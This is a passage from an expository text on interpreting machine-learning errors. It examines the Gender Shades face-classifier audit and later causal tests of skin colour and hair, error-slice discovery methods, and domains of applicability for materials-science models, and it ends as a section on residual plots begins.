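(Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of a product's "female" answers that were wrong. But their numbers fit the group sizes only if the rate is the share of each group that the product mislabelled.)

The table also shows that Face++ classified 34.5% of the darker women and 99.3% of the darker men as male. A product can make few errors on darker men and still have a problem with dark skin. If a classifier tended to label people with dark skin as male, it would get darker men right and darker women wrong. A classifier that ignored skin and tended to label people with short hair as male would produce the same pattern if many of the darker women had short hair.

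Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality could explain the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, with less variation in pose, so the products might have been failing on poor photographs. South Africa's portraits were of comparable resolution to the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types, so the researchers repeated the analysis on those 437 pictures alone. The products' error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, and none made any errors on lighter-skinned women. The comparison is somewhat weak because only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, but it makes image quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

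"Gender Shades" could not separate the effect of skin type from the effects of other traits that vary with it. In the full set, 86% of the African members of parliament had darker skin, compared with 3% of the European members, so grouping people by skin type was almost the same as grouping them by continent. Faces, hairstyles, make-up and clothes could all differ between the two groups. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin might not be fully responsible for the errors, and that it might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the products' training data.

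### Lightening the skin

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated the cause in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Most of them worked at IBM, and they began by testing the August 2018 version of IBM's Watson. They couldn't use the original portraits under the terms of use, so they assembled a closely matching set of 1,204 members of the same six parliaments. Watson's accuracy was 82.5% on darker-skinned women, 98.5% on lighter-skinned women and over 99% on both groups of men.

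The researchers edited the photographs to test whether skin colour mattered. A digital picture can be stored as one channel for brightness and two for colour. They found that skin differed between the portraits almost entirely in brightness, so they could lighten a face by changing one channel. One method added a constant to the brightness values. The other, optimal transport, reshaped the distribution of brightness to match that of a lighter face, which took longer but looked more realistic.

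Watson returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 is classified as "male". When the constant shift was used to lighten the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women, 86.6% of their scores moved by no more than 0.1. Lightening corrected only 5 of Watson's errors with this method and 9 with optimal transport. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women produced 0 or 2 new errors, depending on the method. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect on the classifier's decisions.

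This is the kind of experimental evidence that was missing in the wildlife camera case, and the changes in score describe Watson's function without using the labels. An accuracy of 82.5% means about 37 errors out of 212, so the 5 or 9 that lightening corrected were between one in seven and one in four of Watson's errors. The constant-shift scores were also averaged over many degrees of lightening, so the slight shifts would dilute any effect of the large ones. Skin colour seems not to have been the main reason for Watson's errors, but it may have been a minor one. The evidence against skin colour as a cause is stronger for the women whom Watson scored above 0.9 for "male", since their scores hardly moved.

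Muthukumar's 2019 follow-up, *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, repeated the test on DEX, an open-source classifier from ETH Zurich. Lightening the faces of 177 darker-skinned women corrected the classification of 8 or 10 of them, depending on the method. The average score shifted slightly but detectably with both methods. The follow-up is more cautious than the original and only raises the possibility that broader differences between ethnic groups are the cause. It also acknowledges that the edited faces don't always look real and that the editing may suppress or exaggerate the lighting in a picture. The sample had originally included 212 darker-skinned women, but the software that finds faces for DEX to classify missed 35 of them (16.5%), compared with 8.4% of the lighter-skinned women. An accuracy figure for DEX on the remaining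 faces leaves out those failures.

### Hair, and the classifiers that never saw it

Muthukumar and colleagues had noticed that most of the darker-skinned women whom Watson took for men had short hair. They labelled all the women's hair by hand and split the results again:

| Watson's accuracy | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

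They counted 29 women with short hair among the 33 darker-skinned women whom Watson got wrong. Since 72% of all the darker-skinned women had short hair, we would expect about 24 of the 33 even if hair length made no difference. Hair length is still relevant to error in Salmon's statistical sense, and lighter-skinned women, of whom 46% had short hair, show the same pattern.

How much of the gap could hair account for? Suppose the darker-skinned women had worn their hair short as often as the lighter-skinned women did, and that the accuracy in each cell had stayed the same. Their overall accuracy would have been

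0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% ≈ 84%

With darker-skinned women's actual hair lengths, the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 95% for lighter-skinned women. So the difference in hair length would account for roughly 4 of the 15 points between the two groups. These figures are rough because the published numbers don't quite agree. The overall accuracy implies 37 errors among darker-skinned women, the hair table implies about 43, and the number given in the text is 33. But the figures suggest that hair length explains at most part of the gap, because Watson did worse on darker-skinned women at either length.

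This is only a calculation from a table, though, and short hair could be a proxy for something else, such as age or less make-up. Changing only the hair in each picture would have been the obvious test, but Muthukumar and colleagues judged that the image-editing tools of 2018 could not do this convincingly. They removed the hair instead, by cropping each picture to the face. They could not do this with Watson, so they built other classifiers for the cropped pictures. One used numerical features from a different IBM service, and another used features from a network trained on VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. Both used a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes, to classify the features.

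The classifier was still less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women. With the IBM features, it scored 66.3% and 80.6%, respectively. With the other features, it scored 82.5% and 97.6%, or 75.4% and 95.5% with a different setting. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that hair length was not the cause of the unequal accuracy either.

The experiment shows that a classifier can have this gap without any information about hair, but it does not show that hair had no effect on Watson's classifications. Watson was a different model, with different training, and its input was the whole picture. It may have relied on hair, while the cropped-image classifiers relied on whatever was left and misclassified the same women for another reason. To rule out hair as a cause of Watson's errors, someone would have had to change the hair in pictures that Watson classified.

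The same difficulty affects the paper's most interpretive result. After setting skin and hair aside, Muthukumar and colleagues asked which parts of a face are enough to produce an answer. They used contrastive explanations, a method that searches for the smallest part of an image that the classifier would still put in the same class on its own. The method repeatedly picked out the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, often with what looked like make-up, and the nose and forehead for men. The team suggested that a network trained mostly on celebrities had learned lipstick and prominent cheekbones as signs of a woman, and that these signs worked less well for women of African descent. This explanation is plausible and, unlike the error table, describes what a classifier responds to. But the method needed access to a network's insides, which IBM's service did not give, so the team ran it on yet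 another classifier, a small one of their own that scored 70.5% on darker-skinned women. They also did not alter the lips or cheeks in the images to see whether the errors went away.

### Changing hair on faces that do not exist

Two years later, image generators had improved enough for a better experiment. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic photograph of a person who doesn't exist. They asked people to rate generated faces for attributes such as skin colour and hair length, and fitted linear models to predict these ratings from each face's numbers. The team used these models to find how to change the numbers to make the hair longer or the skin darker, then adjusted the changes to affect other attributes as little as possible.

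They made 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set starts from one random face and shows it with every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Because the people are invented and have no recorded gender, human annotators judged every picture, and their judgements served as the true labels. They then tested two classifiers they had trained, one on CelebA, a popular set of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, which was designed to be more balanced.

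On the parliamentary portraits, both classifiers reproduced the pattern from *Gender Shades*, with by far the most errors on darker-skinned women. On the generated faces the pattern was different. Women with shorter hair suffered more errors, whatever their skin colour, and changing the skin colour had no consistent effect. To allow for attributes that had shifted by accident, the team also fitted a regression to the errors:

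log odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x indicates whether a face has some attribute, such as a beard or dark skin, and each β estimates how much that attribute changes the odds of an error when the other attributes stay fixed. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had substantial effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

The experiment pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair as sources of the two classifiers' errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, along with more children, teenagers and possibly older people. Anyone who looked only at the portraits would blame gender and skin colour for the errors, and might add more darker-skinned women.

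This agrees with the lightening tests on skin colour but contradicts what Muthukumar and colleagues concluded about hair, though the two teams studied different classifiers and both could be right about their own. Balakrishnan and colleagues also say that almost none of the lighter-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues had put the figure at 46% for the same portraits. The teams evidently drew the line between short and long hair in different places, and a breakdown by hair length depends on where that line is.

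The synthetic faces also had faults. When the generator lengthened a man's hair, it sometimes gave him a beard, which probably hid any tendency for long hair to make the classifiers misclassify men as women. When it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings. The annotators had recorded beards but not earrings, so the regression could adjust only for beards. If the classifiers associated earrings with women, the generated darker-skinned women would have been easier to classify than real ones, which might have narrowed the skin-colour gap. The regression also assumes that each attribute acts separately, which Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. They left out commercial products because companies can change them without notice. Their results are therefore good evidence that hair length affected two research classifiers, but only a reason to suspect that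 it affected the products Buolamwini and Gebru had audited.

### When software names the group

Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type and gender before they started, and Muthukumar and colleagues thought of hair only after looking through the mistakes. Researchers have since tried to automate this step. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task for a fixed model and a set of labelled examples. The software must find groups, or slices, in which

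average loss in the slice > average loss overall + ε

where ε is a margin that the user chooses. The members of a slice should also be as alike as possible, so that a person can make sense of it. (Subgroup discovery, which materials scientists have used to look for regions of low error, is a close relative.)

*HiBug2* (2025) explains that early methods cluster the failures and then describe them, often with a second model that writes captions. Others start from a list of attributes and search for combinations with high error. Both approaches produce a phrase such as "blonde men", which describes a group but reads like a reason for the failures. A captioning model has access to the pictures in the group but not to how the classifier processed them, so its phrase can describe the people accurately and have no bearing on why the classifier failed. *VISLIX* (2025) adds that such descriptions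 tend to be general and miss finer-grained errors.

Two recent methods try, in different ways, to check descriptions of failures against the classifier's actual errors. *GH-ESD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple (2025), deals with models that locate objects in pictures. A language model proposes descriptions of likely failures, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits the description, from 0 to 1. The software keeps the description only if the error rate rises with the score. It rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors showed no steady trend, and kept a description of dumpsters that look like trucks.

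To measure success, the team had three experts define 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching them to pictures. For each object-detection failure, the team counted how many of the ten pictures that the software ranked highest in its slice belonged there. The share was 73% for GH-ESD and 63% for *HiBug2*. The slices also helped repair a detector. Retraining it on all the training pictures containing bicycles raised its bicycle score from 27.2 to 28.6, while giving extra weight to the pictures that fitted the failing description raised it to 33.6.

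The trend test is more demanding than a comparison of two error rates, but it still tests only for association. Hair length and dark skin would probably both have passed it on the parliamentary portraits, even though lightening the skin changed little. The successful repair also does not prove that people standing in front of bicycles caused the errors, because extra training on the right pictures can help even if they were chosen by a feature that merely accompanies the real difficulty.

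*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that most descriptions of slices are disconnected from the model's own reasoning. In one of its examples, from a classifier that sorts faces by sex, two older methods attributed a group of errors on women to the words "native" and "man". CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether each of a list of human concepts, such as "blonde hair" or "heavy makeup", is present and then compute the answer from those estimates alone. An investigator can therefore overwrite one estimate, such as the one for blonde hair, and see how the answer changes. CB-SLICE does this for every concept, keeps the ones that change the answers most, and groups the errors by the model's estimates of those concepts.

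The results distinguish two kinds of failure that an error rate combines but that would need different repairs. When the model had to add two handwritten digits, one slice contained pictures in which it misread a 3 on the right as a 2. In other slices, the model recognised every listed concept correctly but still gave the wrong answer, usually because the combination was rare in training. One such slice was men with blonde hair and no big nose, who made up about 1.5% of the male pictures, compared with about 22% for women with the same features.

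This comes much closer to interpretation than a caption does because it intervenes on the model. But CB-SLICE labels a slice with the concepts that, when altered, most change which slice a picture falls into. These may not be the concepts that most change the model's answer, although the earlier filtering makes some overlap likely. The larger limitation also arose with the cropped faces. As far as anyone outside IBM could tell, Watson was not a concept bottleneck model, and an investigator who trained one on the same portraits would learn why the new model failed, not why Watson did.

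A group's name is therefore best treated as a possible explanation for the errors. "Darker-skinned women" accurately described the people whom the three products misjudged most often, but it was misleading as an explanation to the extent that it drew attention to skin. The name explains the errors when changing the trait it refers to, in pictures given to the same classifier, changes the classifier's answers.

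### What audits report now

Face analysis software still performs unevenly across demographic groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. In a 2019 report, NIST found that rates of false positives, where the software matches two different people, often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people. Rates of missed matches usually varied by factors below 3. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the latest round of tests changed the top of the rankings but still showed gaps between groups. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that the best software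 for estimating a person's age depends on the use case, and that the rankings change with the demographic group, the image resolution and the age threshold.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page compares pairs of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, using one threshold for everybody. It attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between the faces and says they occur even with pristine photographs. Such photographs rule out poor image quality as the cause, much as the South African portraits did. But people who grew up among similar faces may easily tell apart two faces that a classifier can't, so a table of false positives can't show how much of the problem lies in the faces and how much in what the software learned to compare.

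The most detailed current benchmark is probably Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, collected 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas. The labels cover age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, as well as hairstyle, lighting, camera and much else. A post about the project, *FHIBE*, reports that models tended to do better on younger people and people with lighter skin, though not for every model or task. It also claims that such detailed labels help researchers find out why disparities emerge. The face verification results give this claim some support. Accuracy was lower for people who use she/her pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced the difference to greater variety in their hairstyles, which an audit without hair labels would have missed.

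Labeling more attributes reveals more possible causes of a classifier's errors, but leaves fewer images in each group. Crossing age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone divides FHIBE into 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, which is too few for a reliable error rate, and adding hairstyle would divide the groups further. An experimenter who edits hairstyles can produce as many matched pairs as she needs, provided that the edits don't also introduce other differences, such as earrings.

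### The disparity without its cause

None of the later experiments weakens the main finding of *Gender Shades*, that the three products misjudged darker-skinned women in those portraits far more often than anyone else. That finding holds whatever the reason. If a product fails women with short hair, and darker-skinned women in some population wear their hair short more often, then the failures still fall mostly on them. A company deciding whether to buy the product, or a regulator deciding whether to object to it, could act on the table alone.

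Knowing the cause matters more when someone wants to predict the error rate for other people or reduce it. If hair length explains much of the gap, the gap should shrink among women with long hair and grow where short hair is common, and new training pictures should vary in hair length as well as skin colour. The audit could not support those predictions because it did not separate the effects of hair length and skin colour. The results from synthetic faces do support them for two research classifiers. The only evidence for Watson is the lightening test, which makes skin colour unlikely to be the main cause of the errors but does not identify the main cause.

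## Domain of applicability: where three materials models can be trusted

A breakdown by group shows where a model goes wrong. Chemists who use models to predict the properties of untested substances also want to know where they can rely on a model, which they call its domain of applicability. A model fitted to small organic molecules, for instance, may do well on other small organic molecules but badly on metal salts.

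Regulators have asked for such a description since 2004. They had in mind quantitative structure–activity relationships, or QSARs, which are models that predict what a chemical does, such as how toxic it is, from its molecular structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five things that should accompany a QSAR:

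1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property that the model predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. measures of fit, robustness and predictive power
5. a mechanistic interpretation, "if possible"

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) treats the domain, the performance measures and the interpretation as separate items, of which only the interpretation is optional. A model without an interpretation may still be useful to a regulator, and a single model may have several interpretations. For an equation, an interpretation can explain what each input means physically and how it relates to the way the chemical acts. For a model that detects suspicious molecular fragments, it can explain which reactions those fragments cause or prevent.

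The separation is not complete, because the 2004 notes include mechanisms of action among the things that limit a domain. A model might be reliable only for chemicals that harm fish in one particular way, and drawing that boundary requires some knowledge of mechanisms. But using a mechanism to describe a domain doesn't necessarily mean that a description of the domain would reveal the mechanism.

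According to the 2023 framework, a model generally performs better within a narrower domain. Anyone who defines a domain therefore has to balance its size against the model's error inside it.

### Three models with nearly the same average error

In *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020) turned this trade-off into a formula and applied it to three models. The models predict formation energy, a measure of stability, for oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium. Some of these oxides might be both transparent and electrically conductive, a combination engineers want for touch screens and solar cells. The data came from a public competition and covered 3,000 oxides, 2,400 for training and 600 for testing.

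All three models use the same kind of regression. They differ in how they turn a crystal into numbers:

- MBTR (many-body tensor representation) uses histograms of the elements present and of the distances between pairs of atoms.
- SOAP (smooth overlap of atomic positions) describes the surroundings of each atom out to a fixed radius.
- The n-gram model counts chains of up to four bonded atoms, an idea borrowed from language processing.

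The three models were almost equally accurate on average, with mean absolute errors of 14.2, 14.1 and 14.7 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per metal atom. None was good enough to identify the most stable structure reliably. Sutton and colleagues used a threshold of 24.9 meV, half the average energy gap between the two most stable structures of the same composition. Each model's error exceeded this threshold on 13% to 16% of the test materials.

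They then looked for a domain for each model by subgroup discovery, a technique that searches a dataset for unusual groups that a few simple conditions can describe. A rule, σ, joins several conditions with "and", and each condition sets an upper or lower limit on one feature. If s of the k materials satisfy the rule, the search maximises

impact(σ) = (s / k) × (average error on all k materials − average error on the s materials)

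The first factor is the rule's coverage and the second is the reduction in error. Because they are multiplied, a tiny region with excellent predictions scores poorly, and so does a huge region where the error is barely below average.

Sutton and colleagues built the rules from a short list of features that a chemist would understand, because the models' inputs run to between 472 and 1,400 numbers per crystal and would make the rules unreadable. Many of the features describe the unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats to build the crystal. Its edges are a, b and c, from longest to shortest; β is the angle between a and c, and γ is the angle between a and b. The team searched for each rule on 500 test materials and measured the errors on the other 100. They did this for six different splits and kept the rule that came up most often.

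| Model | Rule (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre) |
|---|---|
| MBTR | At least 50 atoms in the cell; γ ≤ 98.83°; average Al–O distance ≤ 2.06 Å |
| SOAP | a/c ≤ 3.87; γ < 90.35°; β ≥ 88.68° |
| n-gram | b ≥ 5.59 Å; γ < 90.35°; average Al–O distance ≤ 2.06 Å; average Ga–O distance ≤ 2.07 Å |

| Model | Coverage | Error overall | Error inside | Error outside | Coverage × reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
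| MBTR | 44% | 14.2 | 7.6 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| SOAP | 78% | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.6 | 1.9 |
| n-gram | 52% | 14.7 | 10.2 | 19.6 | 2.3 |

The last two columns follow from the others. For MBTR, the error outside the domain is (14.2 − 0.44 × 7.6) / 0.56 ≈ 19.4, and the product is 0.44 × (14.2 − 7.6) ≈ 2.9. Sutton and colleagues used the relative error, |f(x) − y| / |y|, in their search, so the quantities they maximised differ from these products.

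Inside its domain, the MBTR model's error exceeds the 24.9 meV yardstick for only 1.7% of materials, compared with 12.8% overall. The other two models' errors still exceed it for 9.0% and 10.8% of the materials in their domains. The average errors don't show how reliable each model is inside its domain. Someone screening for new materials can choose which candidates to consider, so she could use the MBTR model and keep to its domain.

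### Domains for a known function

Whether the rules also reveal how the models differ is harder to say. Sutton and colleagues argue that they can, using an invented example with a known formula:

y = x₁³ − x₁ + noise

The noise grows rapidly with x₂, which has no other effect on y. They fitted three kinds of model to data from this formula and searched for a domain of applicability for each.

The linear model's domain was −0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.3, a narrow strip in the middle where a straight line can follow the curve. The second model used radial basis functions, so its predictions depend mainly on nearby training points. Its domain was −3.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.1 and x₂ ≤ 0.1, because at extreme values of x₁ the curve is steep and training points are few. The third model, a cubic polynomial, had a domain of −3.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.1, with no limit on x₁. A single cubic shape covers the whole range, so sparse data at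 the ends have little effect on its predictions. But the model also fits some of the noise at high x₂, which distorts its predictions at very low x₂, where y is almost exactly predictable.

The second and third models have similar average errors, but their domains differ because one generalises locally and the other globally. This is good evidence that a domain can reflect a model's structure. However, Sutton and colleagues could explain the difference because they had chosen the models and written the formula. Someone with only the two rules would learn that extreme values of x₁ cause trouble for one model and not the other, but would have to examine the models to find out why.

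Some of the conditions may have little to do with the models. The errors of a perfect model, f(x) = x₁³ − x₁, would be pure noise. They would still grow with x₂, so the search would give this model an upper limit on x₂ too. That limit reflects how predictable y is, whichever model is used. A rule about errors therefore combines facts about f with facts about y, much as permutation importance does, and readers can't tell them apart from the rule alone.

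### From the rule to the reason

For the real SOAP model, Sutton and colleagues proposed a reason for one condition and tested it. The model described each atom's surroundings out to a radius of 10 Å, but the longest cell edge in the data was about 24 Å. They suspected that a sphere of this size gave a poor picture of long, thin cells, and that this was why the rule excluded cells in which a was more than 3.87 times c. They repeated the procedure with larger radii:

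| Radius | Rule for the SOAP model |
|---|---|
| 10 Å | a/c ≤ 3.87; γ < 90.35°; β ≥ 88.68° |
| 20 Å | a/c ≤ 3.89; γ ≤ 90.35° |
| 30 Å | c ≥ 4.05 Å; γ ≤ 90.35° |

The condition on a/c remained with a radius of 20 Å but disappeared at 30 Å, the only radius tested that was longer than every cell edge. Sutton and colleagues concluded that a radius shorter than the cell directly affects the model's performance on the larger cells.

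Sutton and colleagues did much more than report performance, since they changed one component of the model and observed the effect, as Woodward's account of explanation requires. But they published only the rules for the larger radii, without the errors, so a reader can't check whether predictions for elongated cells improved. The new condition may also exclude many of the same materials as the condition on a/c, since a cell with a very short c tends to have a high a/c. The supplement lists the rule from each of the six splits at the original radius, and one of them already has c ≥ 4.1 Å in place of the condition on a/c, so one condition can replace the other without any change of radius.

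The supplement contains another reason to doubt the radius explanation. As a baseline, the team tested a model whose only inputs were the average properties of the atoms in each compound. This model has no radius and makes the same prediction for every structure with the same composition, yet its rule included a/c ≤ 3.9 in all six splits. Elongated cells therefore seem to go with larger relative errors even in a model without a radius. The radius may well increase SOAP's errors on elongated cells, but these materials are probably hard to predict for some other reason too.

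Sutton and colleagues also suggested why the MBTR rule has a minimum of 50 atoms. The histograms in this representation are not normalised, so their values depend on how many atoms the cell contains, which may make the model fit certain cell sizes better. They didn't test this explanation, but one could normalise the histograms, retrain the model and see whether the condition disappears.

A more direct test, requiring no labels, would be to describe the same crystal with a cell twice as large and see whether the prediction changes. The larger cell alters the model's inputs but not the crystal's true energy per metal atom, so a changed prediction would mean the model is responding to an arbitrary choice of cell. That finding would be an interpretation of the model in the narrow sense, while the rule "at least 50 atoms" is only a reason to look for it.

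### The same models with different rules

The rules also depend on how one measures error. Sutton and colleagues preferred relative error because absolute error was correlated with the formation energy itself (coefficients between 0.33 and 0.40). A search based on absolute error would therefore tend to favour materials with particular energies and hide what is specific to each model. This is a sensible reason, but the search they ran on absolute error for the supplement gave very different rules. In most splits, MBTR and SOAP now had the same rule, with conditions on two angles, the Al–O distance and the share of gallium. It did not include the minimum of 50 atoms or the limit on a/c, the conditions for which explanations had been offered.

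| Model | Coverage (absolute-error search) | Error inside | Coverage × reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 65% | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| SOAP | 65% | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| n-gram | 66% | 11.3 | 2.2 |

SOAP moves from the lowest product to the highest. The supplement also reports that, when coverage and error are weighted differently, SOAP has a domain that matches MBTR's original one in both. MBTR's apparent advantage was therefore partly due to the search settings.

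The result for the composition-only baseline changed even more, although all four models were the same in both searches. In the main search, the baseline's error fell only from 65.5 to 60.2 meV, with 85% coverage, and Sutton and colleagues presented it as a model without a useful domain. The absolute-error search found a domain that covered 43% of materials with an error of 36.9 meV, which is substantially lower but still too large for screening.

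Even the original rules are less distinct than they look. Sutton and colleagues measured the overlap between two domains as the number of materials in both, divided by the number in at least one. For MBTR and SOAP this was 0.57, which they took to show that the domains were substantially different. But if x is the percentage of materials in both, then

x / (44 + 78 − x) = 0.57

and x is about 44. So nearly every material in the MBTR domain is also in the SOAP domain, which is simply larger. By the same calculation, more than nine-tenths of the n-gram domain lies inside SOAP's.

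Rules with different conditions can pick out much the same materials. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) searches for a second description that uses other features to cover a similar set of cases. If the number of atoms and the shape of the cell can each describe the materials on which a model does well, the description a search returns may not give the reason it does well. Similarly, the label "darker-skinned women" in the face audits did not necessarily give the reason for the models' performance on that group.

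### What exactly is readable?

A short summary of the paper on Boley's website describes the result as an interpretable region where a model performs exceptionally well. Sutton and colleagues apply "interpretable" to the region here. *Data-Driven Subgroup Identification for Linear Regression* (2023) uses the word in the same way. It looks for a region where a linear model has low loss, and makes the region interpretable by requiring it to be a box, with each feature inside some range.

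A rule such as SOAP's is a second, very small model that uses a crystal's features to predict whether the first model's error will be low. Anyone can interpret the rule by reading it, but the first model may remain as opaque as before.

Subgroup discovery can also be applied to quantities other than a model's errors. *Towards a Multi-Objective Optimization of Subgroups for the Discovery of Materials* (Foppa, 2023) uses it to look for materials with exceptional properties, such as great hardness. The resulting rules describe y, a fact about the world. Sutton and colleagues applied the search to a model's errors, so their rules describe how f(x) compares with y. The search could also be applied to the outputs f(x) alone, which might give a rule like "the model predicts low energies for small cells with short Al–O distances". All three kinds of rule would be equally easy to read, but only the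 last would describe the model's function.

A readable rule about a model's errors describes only those errors, so calling it an interpretation of the model wrongly implies that the model is as clear as the rule. The rule can still be a valuable clue, as the experiments with SOAP's radius show, and it is more useful than the average error alone for anyone deciding what to investigate.

Sutton and colleagues point out that materials outside a model's domain can contribute to good predictions inside it, so the boundary doesn't separate what the model has learned from what it hasn't. When they retrained each model using only the training materials inside its domain, the error fell by 1.5 meV for MBTR and 1.0 meV for SOAP, but rose by 0.1 meV for the n-gram model.

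### Domains without a readable rule

A domain may seem like an interpretation because it is readable, so we should look at domains that are not. Many researchers define the domain as the region that resembles the training data, rather than directly as the region of low error. They can then measure resemblance by distance or density, without a list of conditions. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), which describes a Python library for chemists, lists eleven such checks, including the distance to the nearest training molecules and the distance to the centre of the training set.

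In *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023) start from errors, as Sutton and colleagues do. They trained a model to predict how well molecules dissolve in water, repeating the training 1,000 times on random parts of a dataset. They labelled the fifth of the molecules with the largest or most variable errors as outliers, then found thresholds on molecular features beyond which outliers were common. Applying 21 thresholds in turn excluded 10.6% of the test molecules, and the root mean squared error on the rest fell from 1.04 after the first threshold to 0.90 after the last.

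These rules are often hard to interpret. One requires a quantity called ATS0p not to exceed 127.37, and few chemists could picture the molecules this excludes. Panapitiya and Saldanha also tried replacing the thresholds with a classifier that predicts which molecules will be outliers. The classifier did better when they excluded many molecules, but they acknowledge that its boundaries are less interpretable.

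They also found that 1,353 of the 4,046 outliers were not structurally unusual. Some of these molecules had close relatives with very different solubilities, which a model could hardly anticipate, and others may have been measured incorrectly. If the measurement is wrong, the error comes from y, the measured solubility, and even a perfect account of the model would not explain it.

The method in Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, has no conditions to read at all. It places a small bump of density on each training material, in a space with one dimension per feature, and adds the bumps together. The dissimilarity of a new material x is

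d = 1 − (density at x) / (highest density at any training material)

so d is 0 where training materials are most crowded and 1 where there are none nearby. The user chooses a cut-off by comparing d with the errors on held-out materials. By one of their definitions, a group of materials is outside the domain if the model does no better on it than guessing the average.

Schultz and colleagues tested four kinds of model on five datasets. They sorted the held-out materials into bins by d, and in 16 of the 20 combinations a single cut-off perfectly separated the bins with acceptable errors from the others. They warn that this result partly reflects the binning and that choosing the best cut-off can overfit. Still, errors generally rose with d. They also criticise methods that allow only one connected region, since a model may be accurate in several. In the invented cubic example, a straight line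 fitted to the curve crosses it three times, so the linear model must also be accurate in two narrow strips further out, which a single box around the middle excludes.

This method uses little information about the model. The formula for d contains the features of the training materials but neither f nor y, so a new steel has the same d whether the model is a neural network or a random forest trained on the same steels. The model affects only the cut-off, which was 0.88 for the neural network, 0.85 for the random forest and 0.43 for a support vector model. In another test, Schultz and colleagues shuffled the true values before training. The resulting model was useless at every value of d, so the densities did not show whether the model had learned anything.

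Such a domain can still show users when to distrust a prediction, which is also the main use of Sutton and colleagues' readable rules, even though a density cut-off does not interpret the model. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes online models that automatically mark each new prediction as inside or outside the domain by this method. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) calls the same check a practical guardrail in a search for new materials.

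Density and distance may work much less well on deep networks, which learn their own features. Schultz and colleagues suggested applying their method to a network's internal representation but did not try it. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on the internal representations of networks that predict materials' properties. In each of 264 settings, they trained a network without some group of materials, such as carbides, and checked whether a detector scored that group higher than familiar materials. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.531, and a density method like that of Schultz and colleagues had 0.518, compared with 0.5 for chance.

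Part of the trouble is that unfamiliar materials are not always harder to predict. In 111 of the settings, the network's error was no higher on the excluded group than on familiar materials. In the other 153, the detectors based on distance and density tended to do better the more the error had grown. Setting aside the predictions that a detector flagged as most unusual would remove some of the worst errors, but the detectors achieved at most 37% of the possible improvement over setting predictions aside at random.

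Yu and colleagues then tested whether the networks' representations contained the information the detectors needed. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the excluded group from the familiar materials using a network's internal numbers. For networks that predict refractive index or shear stiffness, the probes averaged an AUC of about 0.60 and came close to 1 in some settings. For bulk stiffness and two other properties, the probes did no better than chance, even when the two groups differed considerably in composition.

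This result is much closer to an interpretation than any of the domains is, because it concerns what a network's internal representation retains. The probes require each material's group but not its true stiffness. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk stiffness from coarse quantities, such as density and the average stiffness of the bonds, and so discards the details of composition. The probes support the claim that these details are missing, or at least hard to recover, but they don't show which quantities the network uses instead.

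## Residual analysis: two apartment-price models with the same average error

Statisticians were plotting residuals, y − f(x), to find patterns that an average error doesn't show long before chemists searched for domains of applicability. Because a residual has a sign as well as a size, a plot can show that a model predicts too low for some cases and too high for others.

### What residual plots were for

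In simple linear regression, an analyst assumes that

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

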